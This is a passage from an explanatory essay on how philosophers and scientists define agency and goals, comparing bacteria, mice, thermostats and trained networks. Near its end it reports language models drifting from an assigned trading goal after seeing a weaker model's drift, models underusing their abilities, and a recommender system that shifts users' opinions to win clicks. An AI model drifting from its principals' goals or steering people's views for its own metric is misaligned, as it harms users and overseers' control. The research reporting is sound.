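Maturana and Varela answered that a set of catalysts does not determine its own extent in space, because a container that it did not make holds it together. García-Valdecasas finds excluding such sets somewhat arbitrary, since Varela also insisted that autopoiesis concerns the organisation of processes and not the materials involved. But the boundary affects the organisation too. If someone pours the flask's contents into a lake, the molecules drift apart and the cycle stops, whereas a living cell would keep its membrane.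 The flask has the same role as the plates around a convection cell.

Closure of constraints is more vulnerable to the objection because its definition does not mention a boundary. Each catalyst directs the production of the next and is unchanged by the reaction, but it eventually decays and must be replaced. A, B and C therefore appear to be three constraints that maintain one another. Montévil and Mossio leave open whether some complex chemical systems have closure, and whether closure is necessary or sufficient for life. But anyone who holds that closure is the source of goals must then either accept that the chemicals in a flask have goals or add a further condition.

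García-Valdecasas also requires a beneficiary. He argues that the reactions in the flask have none, because the new molecules of A are not the old ones and the "set" is only an abstraction. This argument is incomplete, because a mouse also replaces its molecules, and so would an autogen. He also needs to claim that some higher-order constraint unifies the mouse or the autogen and is missing from the flask.

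He also argues that closure shows only what depends on what, not what anything is for. Hearts are necessary for heart attacks, but causing them is not a heart's function. Defenders of closure have a good reply to this example, which is that a part's function is its contribution to the organisation that maintains it. Pumping blood helps keep the heart alive, whereas a heart attack damages it.

### Parents that die for their young

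If all of an organism's norms come from its own persistence, some common behaviour looks like failure. Pacific salmon swim upriver, spawn and die. In some species of spider, the mother lets her young eat her. This is the worst thing she could do by the standard of self-maintenance, but it seems as goal-directed as her hunting.

One reply is to apply closure to the lineage instead of the individual, as some defenders have done to cover reproduction. Parents produce offspring in which the organisation continues. This explains the spider, but it gives up some of what the first condition was supposed to provide. The individual with the goal is now a chain of spiders, most of them dead or not yet born, and such a chain less obviously marks itself off from its surroundings.

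Evolution offers a more direct explanation. In *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran and Egbert (2013) describe the main rival to their own approach, the philosopher Ruth Millikan's view that a trait works properly if it does what natural selection favoured it for. On this view, the mother spider succeeds because spiders that fed their young in this way left more descendants. Barandiaran and Egbert instead hold that selection favours a trait because it already does something for the organism. That is plausible for kidneys, but the spider's sacrifice never helped any mother to survive. The evolutionary account also has an odd consequence. If an exact copy of a mouse came together by chance, none of its organs could work badly, because it would have no history of selection.

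A third option is to look for self-maintenance above the level of metabolism. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama connect goals to an organism's whole organisation of perceiving and acting, which also has to maintain itself. A smoker's habit shows that such an organisation can have norms that differ from the body's. Each cigarette strengthens the urge that leads to the next, and the habit persists even though it damages the lungs. The account therefore allows for people who pursue goals that shorten their lives. But it also counts many self-reinforcing patterns as having goals, and it would need a further argument to show that the goals belong to a habit rather than to the person who has it.

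### Setting a norm and following it

A system can have a norm without doing anything about it. Barandiaran and Egbert study the gap between the two in a simulated cell that consists of a simple metabolism and a mechanism for climbing food gradients. A smaller example shows the idea. Let *a* be the amount of a chemical that helps to produce itself, and *f* the amount of food:

da/dt = f a² − a

The first term is production, which takes two molecules of the chemical and some food, and the second is decay. When *f* is 1, an amount above 1 grows until something else limits it, and an amount below 1 dies out. If the amount *a* has fallen to 0.8, the chemical can recover only if the food rises above 1.25, and at *a* = 0.5 only if it rises above 2. With *f* at 1, the shortfalls in food are 0.25 and 1. Barandiaran and Egbert call a map of such shortfalls the "normative field". It follows from the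 chemistry, not from anyone's opinion about what is good for the cell. Behaviour follows the norm if its effects are positively correlated with the field, as when a cell short of food moves to where there is more.

*The Challenge of Normativity* (2025) examines whether this is enough. It requires a system to respond, in the present, to the difference between better and worse. Behaviour that happens to be beneficial does not qualify, and neither does behaviour that is beneficial only because of past selection. The paper does not require consciousness, and takes as its model the vague discomfort that makes a person shift position without knowing why. It then compares three minimal models:

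- **The autopoietic model**, which includes Barandiaran and Egbert's cell, explains how a norm arises but not how the cell comes to follow it. The gradient-climbing mechanism is an addition that the metabolism does not affect, so the cell follows its norm "blindly", as Barandiaran and Egbert acknowledge. People are in the same position with radiation, which can kill them although they cannot sense it. The model's norms also all concern keeping an existing individual going, which makes it hard to explain how new kinds of individual arise.
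- **The thermodynamic model** is the bead tree that appears to seek energy. Moving towards higher entropy production could serve as a stand-in for the norm of persisting. But if the tree is only obeying a physical law, it is doubtful that it follows a norm at all.
- **The autogen** is the third model.

The paper concludes that a system can follow a norm in a minimal way by using an existing gradient as a proxy for value, provided that this use is self-directed. For example, a bacterium cannot calculate its chances of survival, but it can detect a sugar gradient, and sugar is a good proxy. The charge around a bead tree could also be a proxy, so the requirement of self-direction matters more than the proxy itself.

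The proviso may also exclude more than it is meant to. The bacterium in Barandiaran and colleagues' table steers in a way that depends on its metabolism. But some bacteria swim towards chemicals they cannot use, so steering can operate separately from the processes that keep a cell alive. If the two were completely separate, a real bacterium would follow its norm as blindly as the simulated one, because *The Challenge of Normativity* does not accept past selection as a substitute for present guidance.

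### Four conditions instead of one

These disputes are partly about how much a single word should cover. López-Díaz and Gershenson divide the territory into four conditions:

| Condition | What the system does | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Makes and maintains the constraints it needs to continue | Order that depends on outside constraints, as in a convection cell |
| Goal-directedness | Steers towards states that keep it viable | A goal that someone else assigned, or settling into equilibrium |
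| Agency | Adjusts its exchanges with its surroundings in the light of possible futures, using structures that it maintains itself | Fixed feedback on variables that a designer chose |
| Open-endedness | Changes which variables, actions and norms matter to it | Adjusting settings within a fixed range of possibilities |

They do not present the four ingredients as stages that every lineage must pass through, and a system can have some without the others. The scheme is stricter than the 2009 definition. Barandiaran and colleagues would call a primitive cell an agent if it pumps out salt when too much has leaked in, because it adjusts its exchanges in a way that keeps it going. López-Díaz and Gershenson would call the same cell autonomous and goal-directed but not anticipatory, because it only corrects what has already gone wrong. To test for anticipation, they propose measuring how much a system's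 internal variables improve predictions of its actions when its history and present circumstances are already known. Experimenters would then disrupt those variables and see whether the system's behaviour becomes less adaptive.

López-Díaz and Gershenson also turn closure into something that a system can have to a greater or lesser extent. Their semantic closure index covers "interpreters", the parts that connect a signal to a response. Each interpreter gets a weight for how much it matters to the system's survival:

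index = weight of the working interpreters that the system maintains itself / weight of all its interpreters

Suppose a parasite relies on three working interpreters with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and its host supplies the one with weight 2. Its index is 8/10 = 0.8. A thermostat scores 0, because a factory made the strip that connects temperature to heating. The flame and the convection cell have no interpreters, so their total weight is zero and the index is undefined. The index can therefore rank parasites and free-living cells, but it cannot measure how close a flame is to being an organism.

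López-Díaz and Gershenson's test for regeneration is more useful for that comparison. An experimenter removes a constraint and watches whether the system restores it. A bacterium regrows lost swimming filaments. A flame restores its air current after a gust, but it cannot replace its wick, and a convection layer cannot rebuild a plate. They recommend reporting the evidence for each constraint separately instead of giving one verdict. The experimenter must first state which boundary and time scale the test assumes, then repeat the test with other plausible choices, because a system may pass with one boundary and fail with another.

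## Whether agency depends on how the observer draws the system

David Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any test for agency depends on a "reference frame", a set of prior decisions about how to describe the system, such as where to draw its boundary. Cummins (2014), in *Agency is Distinct from Autonomy*, had already warned researchers who study self-maintaining systems that agency depends heavily on who is observing and how they frame the observation.

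### Four premises

Abel and colleagues require an agent to have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. The first two conditions come from Barandiaran and colleagues, and the last two split their third condition in two. Abel and colleagues argue that each condition depends on an arbitrary decision by the observer, so agency does too.

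An observer can draw a system's boundary in more than one place. When a person feels their way with a stick, the stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. A thermostat may be the wall switch alone or the switch with its boiler, and a convection cell may be one roll, the whole fluid layer or the layer with its plates. Moving the boundary can change quantities that look like fixed properties of an agent. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) considers a program that learns a video game from a low-resolution copy of the screen. The step that lowers the resolution can count as part of the program or part of the game. In a minimal version, two equally likely screens look identical at low resolution, and the only possible action earns 1 point on one and 0 on the other. The program always predicts 0.5 points. If the resolution step belongs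 to the game, there is only one screen and the prediction is exactly right. If it belongs to the program, there are two screens and the prediction is always off by 0.5. A standard theorem guarantees an average of at least 0.5 points in the first case but only −0.5 in the second, although the program behaves identically in both.

**Source of action.** A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball does not supply the energy for its collapse. To show that such judgements depend on how the system is described, Abel and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues' remark that finding an agent in a causal model depends on the choice of variables. In a model that contains only the thermostat's switch and the boiler, every change starts with the switch, but if the model also contains the room's temperature, the changes start with the room. The convection cell takes its energy from the hot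 plate, but a boundary that includes the plate and its heater puts the source inside the system. A wide enough boundary does this for anything, even the wall, if it also encloses the wrecking ball.

An observer can find a goal that fits any system with outputs. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C behaves as if that were its goal, and a rock behaves as if its goal were to convince observers that it is a rock. To exclude such goals, the observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals. The goal "carry heat upwards faster" does not fit the convection cell below the threshold for convection, but "carry heat upwards faster whenever the Rayleigh number is above 1,708" does, if the observer allows it.

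A thermostat that turns on the heating when the room cools is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change of rule counts, because it follows the same rule all winter. The same is true of the convection cell, since its currents speed up when the plate gets hotter but the laws of fluid motion stay the same.

These examples show that an observer has to make decisions, but they don't establish that every system's agency is relative to those decisions. Once the observer has chosen a boundary, Abel and colleagues require an agent to meet all three remaining conditions. A system that fails the same condition in every frame is therefore never an agent, even if its results on the other conditions vary. A rock would be such a system if it were not the source of its actions in any frame. The premise about sources of action also covers only some systems, for which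 two plausible sets of variables give opposite answers.

An observer has to choose a frame, but the choice need not be arbitrary. If some principles for choosing a frame are defensible, observers who follow them may agree. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which principles are defensible, and that they have neither defined frames mathematically nor proved their claim that agency depends on the frame.

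### How fine is a goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard raise a problem that remains after an observer has chosen a boundary and a set of variables. A goal can be described as a list of statements that are true once the system has reached it. They ask how to distinguish a system with that goal from one whose goal includes one more statement. A tennis player may want to win, or to win in under a certain number of minutes. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in the cheese or relief from hunger.

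Suppose ten details, such as the brand of the cheese and the time of day, were the same in every trial. Each may or may not be part of the mouse's goal, so 2¹⁰, or 1,024, goals fit its behaviour equally well. If the details matter independently, an experimenter can find out which ones are part of the goal in ten reliable trials, changing one detail in each. But there is always another untested detail, so no finite series of trials specifies the goal completely. This supports Rajcic and Søgaard's claim that goals are never fully determinate. It is weaker evidence that there is no fact about whether the mouse has a goal, because all 1,024 candidates include cheese.

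Experiments can also show more exactly what the thermostat's goal is. If someone holds a candle near the metal strip, the heating stays off while the rest of the room gets cold. The thermostat regulates the temperature of its strip, and the room stays at 20 °C only because the two temperatures are usually close. An observer could describe the convection cell's goal as "form steady rolls", "form rolls as wide as the layer is deep" or "carry heat faster". Experiments could distinguish these too, but all the results would follow from the equations for the fluid.

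Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether looking inside a system reveals its goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This shows that a goal can be hard to read from raw weights, but it doesn't rule out that the weights encode one. Testing each network on examples from both tasks would presumably reveal which one it had learned, and researchers have read plans from the activity of a network that plays Sokoban.

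They conclude that measures of goal-directedness show only how well a model fits a system, though they accept that these measures can be useful in practice. However, the observer chooses only the model and does not control how well it fits.

### Patterns that anyone could bet on

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) is the best-known defence of this point. Its simplest example is a picture of 900 black and white dots that form five black squares, with some dots the wrong colour. Sending the colour of each dot takes 900 bits. A message that states the rule for the squares and then lists the exceptions can be shorter. If each dot has a 10% chance of being wrong, an efficient code needs about 420 bits for the exceptions and a little more for the rule. At 50%, the exceptions alone take 900 bits, so the rule saves nothing. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter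 than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody ever finds that description.

Dennett requires the code to work for every possible picture, which rules out naming the picture "F" and sending a single letter. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible pictures, so their names would need up to 900 bits each.

He extends the idea to goals with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off in steps. A cell with exactly two neighbours on keeps its state, a cell with exactly three turns on, and all others turn off. Patterns of these cells can form a computer that is programmed to play chess. To predict its next move from the rule alone, an observer has to calculate a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. An observer who recognises a chess player can instead work out a good move and expect that one. This method takes far less calculation, and it would work even if nobody had noticed the chess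 player.

Convection rolls are also a real pattern by this criterion, because "steady rolls, each as wide as the layer is deep" is far shorter than a list of every molecule's position. Compression alone therefore does not separate goal-seeking systems from dissipative structures. The distinction depends on whether describing a system by its goals compresses its behaviour more than a physical description of similar length does. Adding "it wants to carry heat" to the physical description of a convection cell makes the description longer without adding any predictions.

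Dennett allows that there may be no single best pattern. He imagines Jones and Brown, who bet on what Ella will do. They attribute slightly different beliefs and desires to her, and each treats his own wrong predictions as noise. Both make money, but they disagree about some important cases, including whether she will kill herself. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs, and that the choice is then up to the observer. This concedes much of what Rajcic and Søgaard argue. But the choice is limited, because an observer who bet on Ella as if she were a falling stone would lose money.

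### Relative but not up to the observer

Velocity shows that a property can depend on the observer's frame of reference without being a matter of opinion. Suppose a mouse on a train walks forwards at 0.5 metres per second towards a piece of cheese, while the train moves forwards at 30 metres per second. A passenger measures 0.5 for the mouse and 0 for the cheese, while someone on the platform measures 30.5 and 30. They can convert each other's figures by adding or subtracting 30, and they agree that the mouse is approaching the cheese at 0.5 metres per second.

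Agency does not yet have a conversion rule like the one for velocity. Without one, it is hard to tell whether two observers who disagree about a thermostat are describing the same fact in different terms. The comparison with velocity therefore shows only that agency could be both relative and objective. Jiang achieved something similar to a conversion rule on a small scale by replacing the theorem's assumptions with conditions that refer only to the program's predictions, averaged over the kinds of data it could collect. The new theorem guarantees 0.5 points in the two-screen example wherever the boundary lies.

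Biological functions raise the same issue. John Searle argued that they exist only because people value life and survival. Weber answers in *How Objective Are Biological Functions?* that a statement of function relates a part, its activity, a type of system and a goal state. "The heart's function is to pump blood" is incomplete until someone names a goal state, such as survival. Physiologists can then investigate whether survival depends on the pumping, and valuing survival does not change the answer.

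Theorists of self-maintenance reject the first premise, because they think an organism draws its own boundary. Barandiaran and colleagues contrast organisms with clocks and planetary systems, which are held together by mechanical links and gravity but still need an observer to decide what belongs to them. They cite the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that an organism has an identity of its own, while an artefact has only the identity that people give it by recognising it. By this standard, the manufacturer and users draw the thermostat's boundary. The convection cell is a less clear case, because its currents create the divisions between neighbouring rolls but not the plates above and below.

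When a system makes its own boundary, the observer has less freedom to decide what belongs to it, but still has some. A bacterium makes its own membrane, but an observer can include or exclude the enzymes it releases into the water. The number of constraints in a candle flame also depends on how one counts, as it does for neighbouring convection rolls, because the flame's pool of molten wax, rising air current and hot zone could be separate constraints that help to maintain one another. Observers can also disagree about whether parts such as fur and gut bacteria belong to a mouse, but the mouse looks for cheese whichever of these they count.

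### Relative, graded or unreal

Writers on agency often conflate three claims: that agency is relative to a description, that it comes in degrees, and that it does not exist. None of these implies either of the others. Being on the left is relative but does not come in degrees. A tree's age comes in degrees, but it does not depend on the observer's point of view. The "vital force" that some people in the 18th century thought animated living things does not exist under any description.

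Abel and colleagues treat agency as relative to a frame. Within a frame, a system either has agency or doesn't, though they leave room for a version with degrees. Babcock and McShea instead treat agency as a matter of degree, and they regard the guiding fields that determine the degree as features of the system itself.

The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell also thinks that agency is real but not all or nothing. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), he objects that people use rigid definitions as pass-or-fail checklists. He believes that all living organisms can cause things to happen for reasons of their own. His objection to checklists works well against a sharp cut-off between a bacterium and a mouse, but it does not show that a convection cell must have a little agency, because agency can come in degrees and still be absent from some systems.

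In *Biological agency* (2025), James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne call the idea that all organisms have an agency that physiology and natural selection cannot explain theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine that the goal of a behaviour is the aspect of fitness it serves. He considers the claim that organisms devise their own goals untestable, except in creatures that can report their mental states. The biologist Sonia Sultan replies that agency in her sense involves no conscious desire and that its presence throughout life is a testable hypothesis. The dispute is partly about words. Both sides accept that a hare changes direction to escape a fox, but they disagree about whether "agency" explains anything that the hare's nervous system and evolutionary history do not.

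The philosopher Samir Okasha separates the claim that organisms are agents from the claim that they behave as if they were. He suspects that "agency" is often only a fancier word for an organism's ability to vary its response. His 2018 book, *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, develops the as-if approach much further. Robert Wilson's review describes the book's example of a cactus whose spines are a "strategy" for surviving plant-eating animals. A cactus does not think about strategies, but treating it as a rational agent helps to explain why it has spines.

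Okasha allows this only where there is "unity of purpose", meaning that an organism's traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, its fitness. In some flowering plants, mitochondrial genes, which are inherited only through the female line, stop the plant from producing pollen. This benefits those genes but is not a goal of the plant. Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees, so a plant with a little internal conflict can still be treated as an agent. On either view, as-if agency depends partly on historical facts, such as whether the cactus's spines evolved because they kept animals away, and not only on the observer.

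### A ranking that survives redescription

The eight test systems form 28 pairs. One system in a pair would rank above the other only if it scored higher for agency under every reasonable choice of variables, boundary and class of goals. Some pairs might stay unranked, but the ranking would be robust even if no single choice were correct.

The standard for a reasonable frame must not depend on the answer the observer wants. Tsiokos defines agency relative to several choices, including what counts as outside the system and how far ahead to look, and compares systems only under matching choices. An observer should likewise fix the frame before the trials and use it for both systems. The frame should let the observer predict new trials, as Jones's and Brown's patterns do. Its variables should be things an experimenter can change, which excludes imaginary switches. Its goals should not mention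 the system's own actions, which excludes goals that only restate the behaviour.

These rules still leave difficult cases. A ball on a tilting tray scores higher on maximum entropy goal-directedness than a mouse that finds the cheese four times out of five. One can exclude the tray frame regardless of its score, because it never tests what happens when the usual movement stops leading to the outcome. A description of every neuron in the mouse is harder to exclude, because it predicts very well even though it can hide the mouse's adaptation.

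Comparing systems across frames avoids this difficulty. The mouse adapts to changed consequences in at least one reasonable frame, while the convection cell does so in no known reasonable frame. An observer who prefers to describe neurons can still check both claims. The comparison depends only on which frames count as reasonable, so a critic would have to find a frame that meets the same rules and shows the fluid adapting.

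Such a comparison does not rank the thermostat against the trained go network, because the two criteria disagree. The network comes out far ahead when systems are judged by how well goals predict their behaviour, but Flint's definition favours the thermostat, taken together with its boiler and room.

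## Bacteria, animals and trained networks under the same definitions

Several accounts that exclude the ball in the valley classify living things and machines in surprising ways. The counterfactual test, for example, puts a single bacterium in the same class as a trained network with fixed weights, whereas accounts based on self-maintenance put them far apart. A surprising classification may come from a fault in the definition or from a real similarity between the two systems. One way to test whether the similarity is real is to make the same change to both systems and see whether they respond alike. The definition is at fault if relabelling a variable is enough to change the classification.

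### How a bacterium climbs a gradient

The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims with six to eight rotating filaments called flagella. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* describes how the flagella form a bundle when they turn anticlockwise and push the cell forwards in a fairly straight "run". When they turn clockwise, they fly apart and the cell "tumbles", which points it in a new direction but hardly moves it. With no chemical signal to follow, a run lasts about a second on average and a tumble about a tenth of a second. The cell swims at 20 to 60 micrometres per second. Random jostling can turn it by as much as 90 degrees in ten seconds, so it cannot hold a straight course for long.

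A swimming bacterium is too small to measure the difference in concentration between its two ends, according to *Rhizobial Chemotaxis and Motility Systems at Work in the Soil*. It compares concentrations over time instead. *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* sets out the chemistry:

1. Receptors in the cell's membrane bind attractants, such as certain sugars and amino acids.
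2. This inhibits an enzyme called CheA, which attaches phosphate to a protein called CheY.
3. CheY with phosphate makes the cell tumble, so having less of it leads to longer runs.
4. Two other enzymes add methyl groups to the receptors or remove them, which gradually cancels the effect of the attractant.

The last step lags behind the concentration, so the methyl groups act as a memory of conditions a few seconds ago. Once the cell has adapted, it tumbles at its usual rate even if there is plenty of sugar. *An Agent-Based Model of Signal Transduction in Bacterial Chemotaxis* reports that the cell can respond to a change of only about one part in a thousand in the share of its receptors that are occupied.

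### A network that follows the same rule

Some detailed models of this system have as many as 158 equations, but one or two can often describe the pathways that mainly control swimming, according to *Identification of the governing equation of stimulus-response data for run-and-tumble dynamics*. A very small network can therefore do roughly the same job. Suppose a swimming robot has a network with one memory unit and these fixed weights:

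signal = concentration − memory

memory_new = 0.5 × memory + 0.5 × concentration

The robot tumbles less when the signal is positive. If the memory and the concentration both start at 10 and the concentration jumps to 14, the signal is 4, then 2, then 1, then 0.5. The robot responds to the rise and then adapts, as the bacterium does. In matching surroundings, the two must be classified alike under definitions based only on behaviour. That classification is correct because they steer in the same way.

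It is harder to apply the criterion of Kagan and colleagues, which requires a system's own past activity to change its rule. One can also write the second equation as

memory_new = memory + 0.5 × signal

In this form, the network's output adjusts the baseline that the network subtracts from its next input. The network meets the condition if the baseline counts as part of its rule, but not if the baseline counts as a stored state, because the rule is then fixed. The robot is the same in both cases, so the definition is at fault here.

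Kagan and colleagues also propose ways to measure adaptivity. In one, they fed three devices a wave whose frequency rose from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second, and estimated how strongly each device responded in successive four-second windows. A thermostat's response stayed constant, and that of a memristor, an electronic component whose resistance depends on past voltage, settled to a constant level. A memristor with added feedback, modelled on the way biological receptors adapt, responded more strongly as the frequency rose. However, a fixed filter can also respond more strongly at higher frequencies. A continuous version of the robot's network with a one-second memory would respond about half as strongly at 0.1 cycles per second as at 10, although its weights never change. In another test, they repeat the same input and look for slow drift in the response. This rules out fixed filters, but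 it only detects rules that change slowly compared with the input.

Kagan and colleagues present adaptivity as necessary but not sufficient for agency, so they need not call the adaptive memristor an agent. But even a necessary condition must produce consistent results for the same system.

### When the gradient leads to harm

If the place with the most sugar also contains a poison that the bacterium cannot detect, the bacterium will swim up the gradient and die. Its methyl groups record how much sugar there was a few seconds ago, but not whether swimming towards sugar benefited it. The robot will swim into a drain at the top of its gradient for the same reason.

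Horibe and Suzuki (2025) note in *Agency at the Interface* that bacteria turn away from sugars and amino acids that normally attract them when these become concentrated enough to upset the cell's water balance or acidity. This looks like a response to consequences, but it could also be a second inherited reflex, triggered by acidity or water loss. An experimenter could test this by causing a harm that the cell has no sensor for. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* points out that how strongly a compound attracts bacteria is only loosely related to how much it helps them grow. This suggests that bacteria follow cues and do not track benefits closely.

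Natural selection can change the rule even if no single bacterium does. If 999 in 1,000 bacteria are attracted to the poisoned sugar, and the attraction reduces their descendants by 10% per generation relative to the rest, the unattracted bacteria are in the majority after 66 generations. Horibe and Suzuki describe a real case of this kind. *E. coli* turns down its genes for respiration when the temperature rises, because in its usual surroundings warmth tends to come before a lack of oxygen. When experimenters reversed the relationship, the bacteria evolved a weaker response.

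Retraining does the same for the robot. If a weight *w* multiplies the signal, the robot swims up the gradient when *w* is positive and down when it is negative. Engineers could train it to swim down by minimising the error (*w* + 1)². With a step size of 0.25, gradient descent takes *w* from 1 to 0, then to −0.5 and −0.75. After two steps *w* is negative, so the robot avoids what it used to approach.

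For this reason, Kenton and colleagues count training by reward as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. They do not discuss bacteria, but by the same reasoning the evolving population is the agent and the single cell is not. Many biologists would reject this conclusion, but it reflects a similarity between the cell and the frozen policy, since neither revises its rule when the rule starts to cause harm.

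The distinction also matters for existing software. Kenton and colleagues describe a recommender system that uses a model of the user to choose the content it predicts will get the most clicks. If engineers fit this model to past clicks, a change in how content shifts people's opinions will change the model, and then the recommendations. They conclude that such a system can influence people in a goal-directed way. Someone who examined only one frozen version of the system could miss this.

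### Learning with fixed weights

A mouse can change its rule within its lifetime, for example by learning to go right when the left side of a maze stops leading to cheese. Even a very simple network with fixed weights can do this. Suppose a network chooses between two levers and stores one bit that determines which lever it presses next. It keeps the bit after a reward and flips it after a failure. If the left lever stops giving rewards and the right one starts, the network fails once and then switches, so its policy for the next press changes without any change to its weights.

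The important difference is that the lever network's memory records something about the result of its last action, while the bacterium and the swimming robot store only a concentration. Fixed weights are therefore not a reliable sign of a fixed policy.

Language models are a stronger example. A language model can read that a game's controls now work in reverse and change its moves accordingly. If each conversation counts as one trial, the model's policy is fixed, because nothing carries over to the next, but if each move counts as a trial, the policy can change, because the text so far carries over. Both descriptions are correct for their own time scale, and an experimenter can test the second by reversing the controls halfway through a conversation without telling the model.

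| System | Revises a rule that has become harmful? | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Single bacterium | No | Only the level it compares with |
| Population of bacteria | Yes, if the harm affects reproduction | Which variants are common |
| Mouse | Often, after some trials | Connections in its brain |
| Swimming robot with fixed weights | No | Only the level it compares with |
| Language model with fixed weights | Sometimes, within a conversation | The text it is working from |
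| Training run | Yes, if the error or reward reflects the harm | The weights |

Every system in the table keeps something fixed. The lever network would keep pursuing rewards even if they damaged it, and a mouse will drink water sweetened with saccharin even though saccharin provides no energy. Within its lifetime, an animal learns new ways to get what it seeks more readily than it learns to seek different things.

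In a language model, the context can affect the goal as well as the means. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a stock-trading simulation in which language models had to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund. Recent models mostly kept to this goal even under pressure to abandon it. But when given a history in which a weaker model had already drifted from the goal, they often continued the drift. The weights were the same in both conditions, so a model's weights alone may not determine a single goal.

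### Cells inside organisms

An immune cell may be chasing a bacterium through the body of a mouse that is looking for cheese. The cell and the mouse both seem to be pursuing something, and interventions can distinguish their targets. Moving the cheese changes the mouse's path but not the cell's, and moving the bacterium does the opposite. Each is a candidate agent for a different outcome, so an account can allow agency at both levels without choosing a "real" agent or counting the same thing twice.

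It is harder to say when the whole has agency beyond that of its parts. The computer scientist Richard Watson, in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, proposes measuring how well a system resolves conflicts, or "frustrations", between its parts. Resolving them can require delayed gratification, which means temporarily accepting a worse state to reach a better one.

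Suppose four cells in a row can each be on or off, and each tends to match its neighbours. The first and last links have strength 3, and the middle link has strength 2. Define the mismatch as the total strength of the links whose two cells differ. If the first two cells are on and the other two are off, the mismatch is 2. Switching on the third cell raises it to 3, and then switching on the fourth lowers it to zero. If cells switch only when doing so immediately lowers the mismatch, they never leave the starting state, because every single switch raises it.

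Passing through a worse state to reach a better one is not enough, because heat can also make a row of tiny magnets do this. Watson adds that the ability must belong to the system and not merely to its parts or its design, which is possible if experience has changed the relationships between the parts. If earlier experience had strengthened the middle link from 2 to 4, the total would now fall from 4 to 3 to 0, so the cells' own responses would lead them through the worse state. This requirement separates organisms from most passive structures, but it does not obviously exclude trained networks, whose connections also change with experience.

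In cancer, the two levels come into conflict. Healthy cells divide, stop dividing or die in response to signals from the tissue around them, and this usually serves the body. Cancer cells keep dividing at the body's expense. The biologist Michael Levin, who argues that living things pursue goals at many scales, describes this as the cell's goals shrinking from maintaining a body to maintaining itself, with the rest of the body becoming part of its surroundings. A project summary from the John Templeton Foundation concludes from cases such as cancer and gut microbes that real organisms are not unified agents.

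Levin's description may credit the individual cancer cell with too much agency. A cell that can't stop dividing could be following a broken rule as rigidly as a bacterium swimming into poison. But the population of cancer cells adapts. When a drug kills most of a tumour, a few resistant cells may survive and multiply, so the next round of treatment works less well. By the counterfactual test, a tumour is an agent in the same sense as an evolving population of bacteria.

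Kenton and colleagues' algorithm does not reliably separate the levels when there is no conflict between them. It would merge healthy cells that all served the body's survival into a single agent, just as it merges a person and a robot that share a utility. Kenton and colleagues regard merging the person and the robot as a mistake and hope to correct it by considering what each remembers. Merging the cells is only partly a mistake, because they all depend on the body even though each also senses and responds in its own way.

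### How much of its ability a language model uses

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* scores a model's performance against what its capabilities allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of capabilities − random result)

The tests take place in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. For an 8-centimetre block, the typical error is 0.8 centimetres, and averaging 16 measurements reduces it to 0.2 centimetres.

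The researchers measured a model's capability by asking it only to estimate the height of a single block and recording its errors. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it estimated every block that well. With four blocks, two chosen at random have an average total height of 15 centimetres, and the two tallest reach 17. If a model's estimates are good enough for 16.8 centimetres but its towers average 16.2, it has achieved 1.2 of the 1.8 centimetres it could have gained over random choice, so its score is 0.67.

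A second task gives the heights and asks for two towers as equal as possible. A third task also requires the model to build the towers, while 20% of its actions go wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupt it. The last task combines all these demands.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their capabilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor pair of towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Neither did the third task perfectly, but both did it about as well as their separate abilities allowed.

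The models ranked similarly across the four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement did not close the gap. The researchers also found that longer texts did not explain the drop in performance. All eight models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

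The method assumes a model uses its full ability on the small tasks, and it measures only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model that has learned to keep its answers short may be pursuing brevity effectively when it stops taking measurements. The score also cannot identify agents. A ball on a tilting tray scores a perfect 1 for reaching the lower side, because it does as well as it can. This would be a flaw in a definition of agency, but the researchers use the score only to compare systems that can already take on a task.

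More recent experiments by Arghal and colleagues show how training can interfere with an assigned goal. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, move through small grids to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of runs, compared with about 50% expected if the key had no effect on its choice.

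Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training data that keys are useful in games. If so, a key attracts the model roughly as a sweetener attracts a bacterium. Each is a cue that used to accompany success and still attracts when it no longer helps. The causes differ, but an experimenter can reveal both attractions by removing the benefit and leaving the cue.

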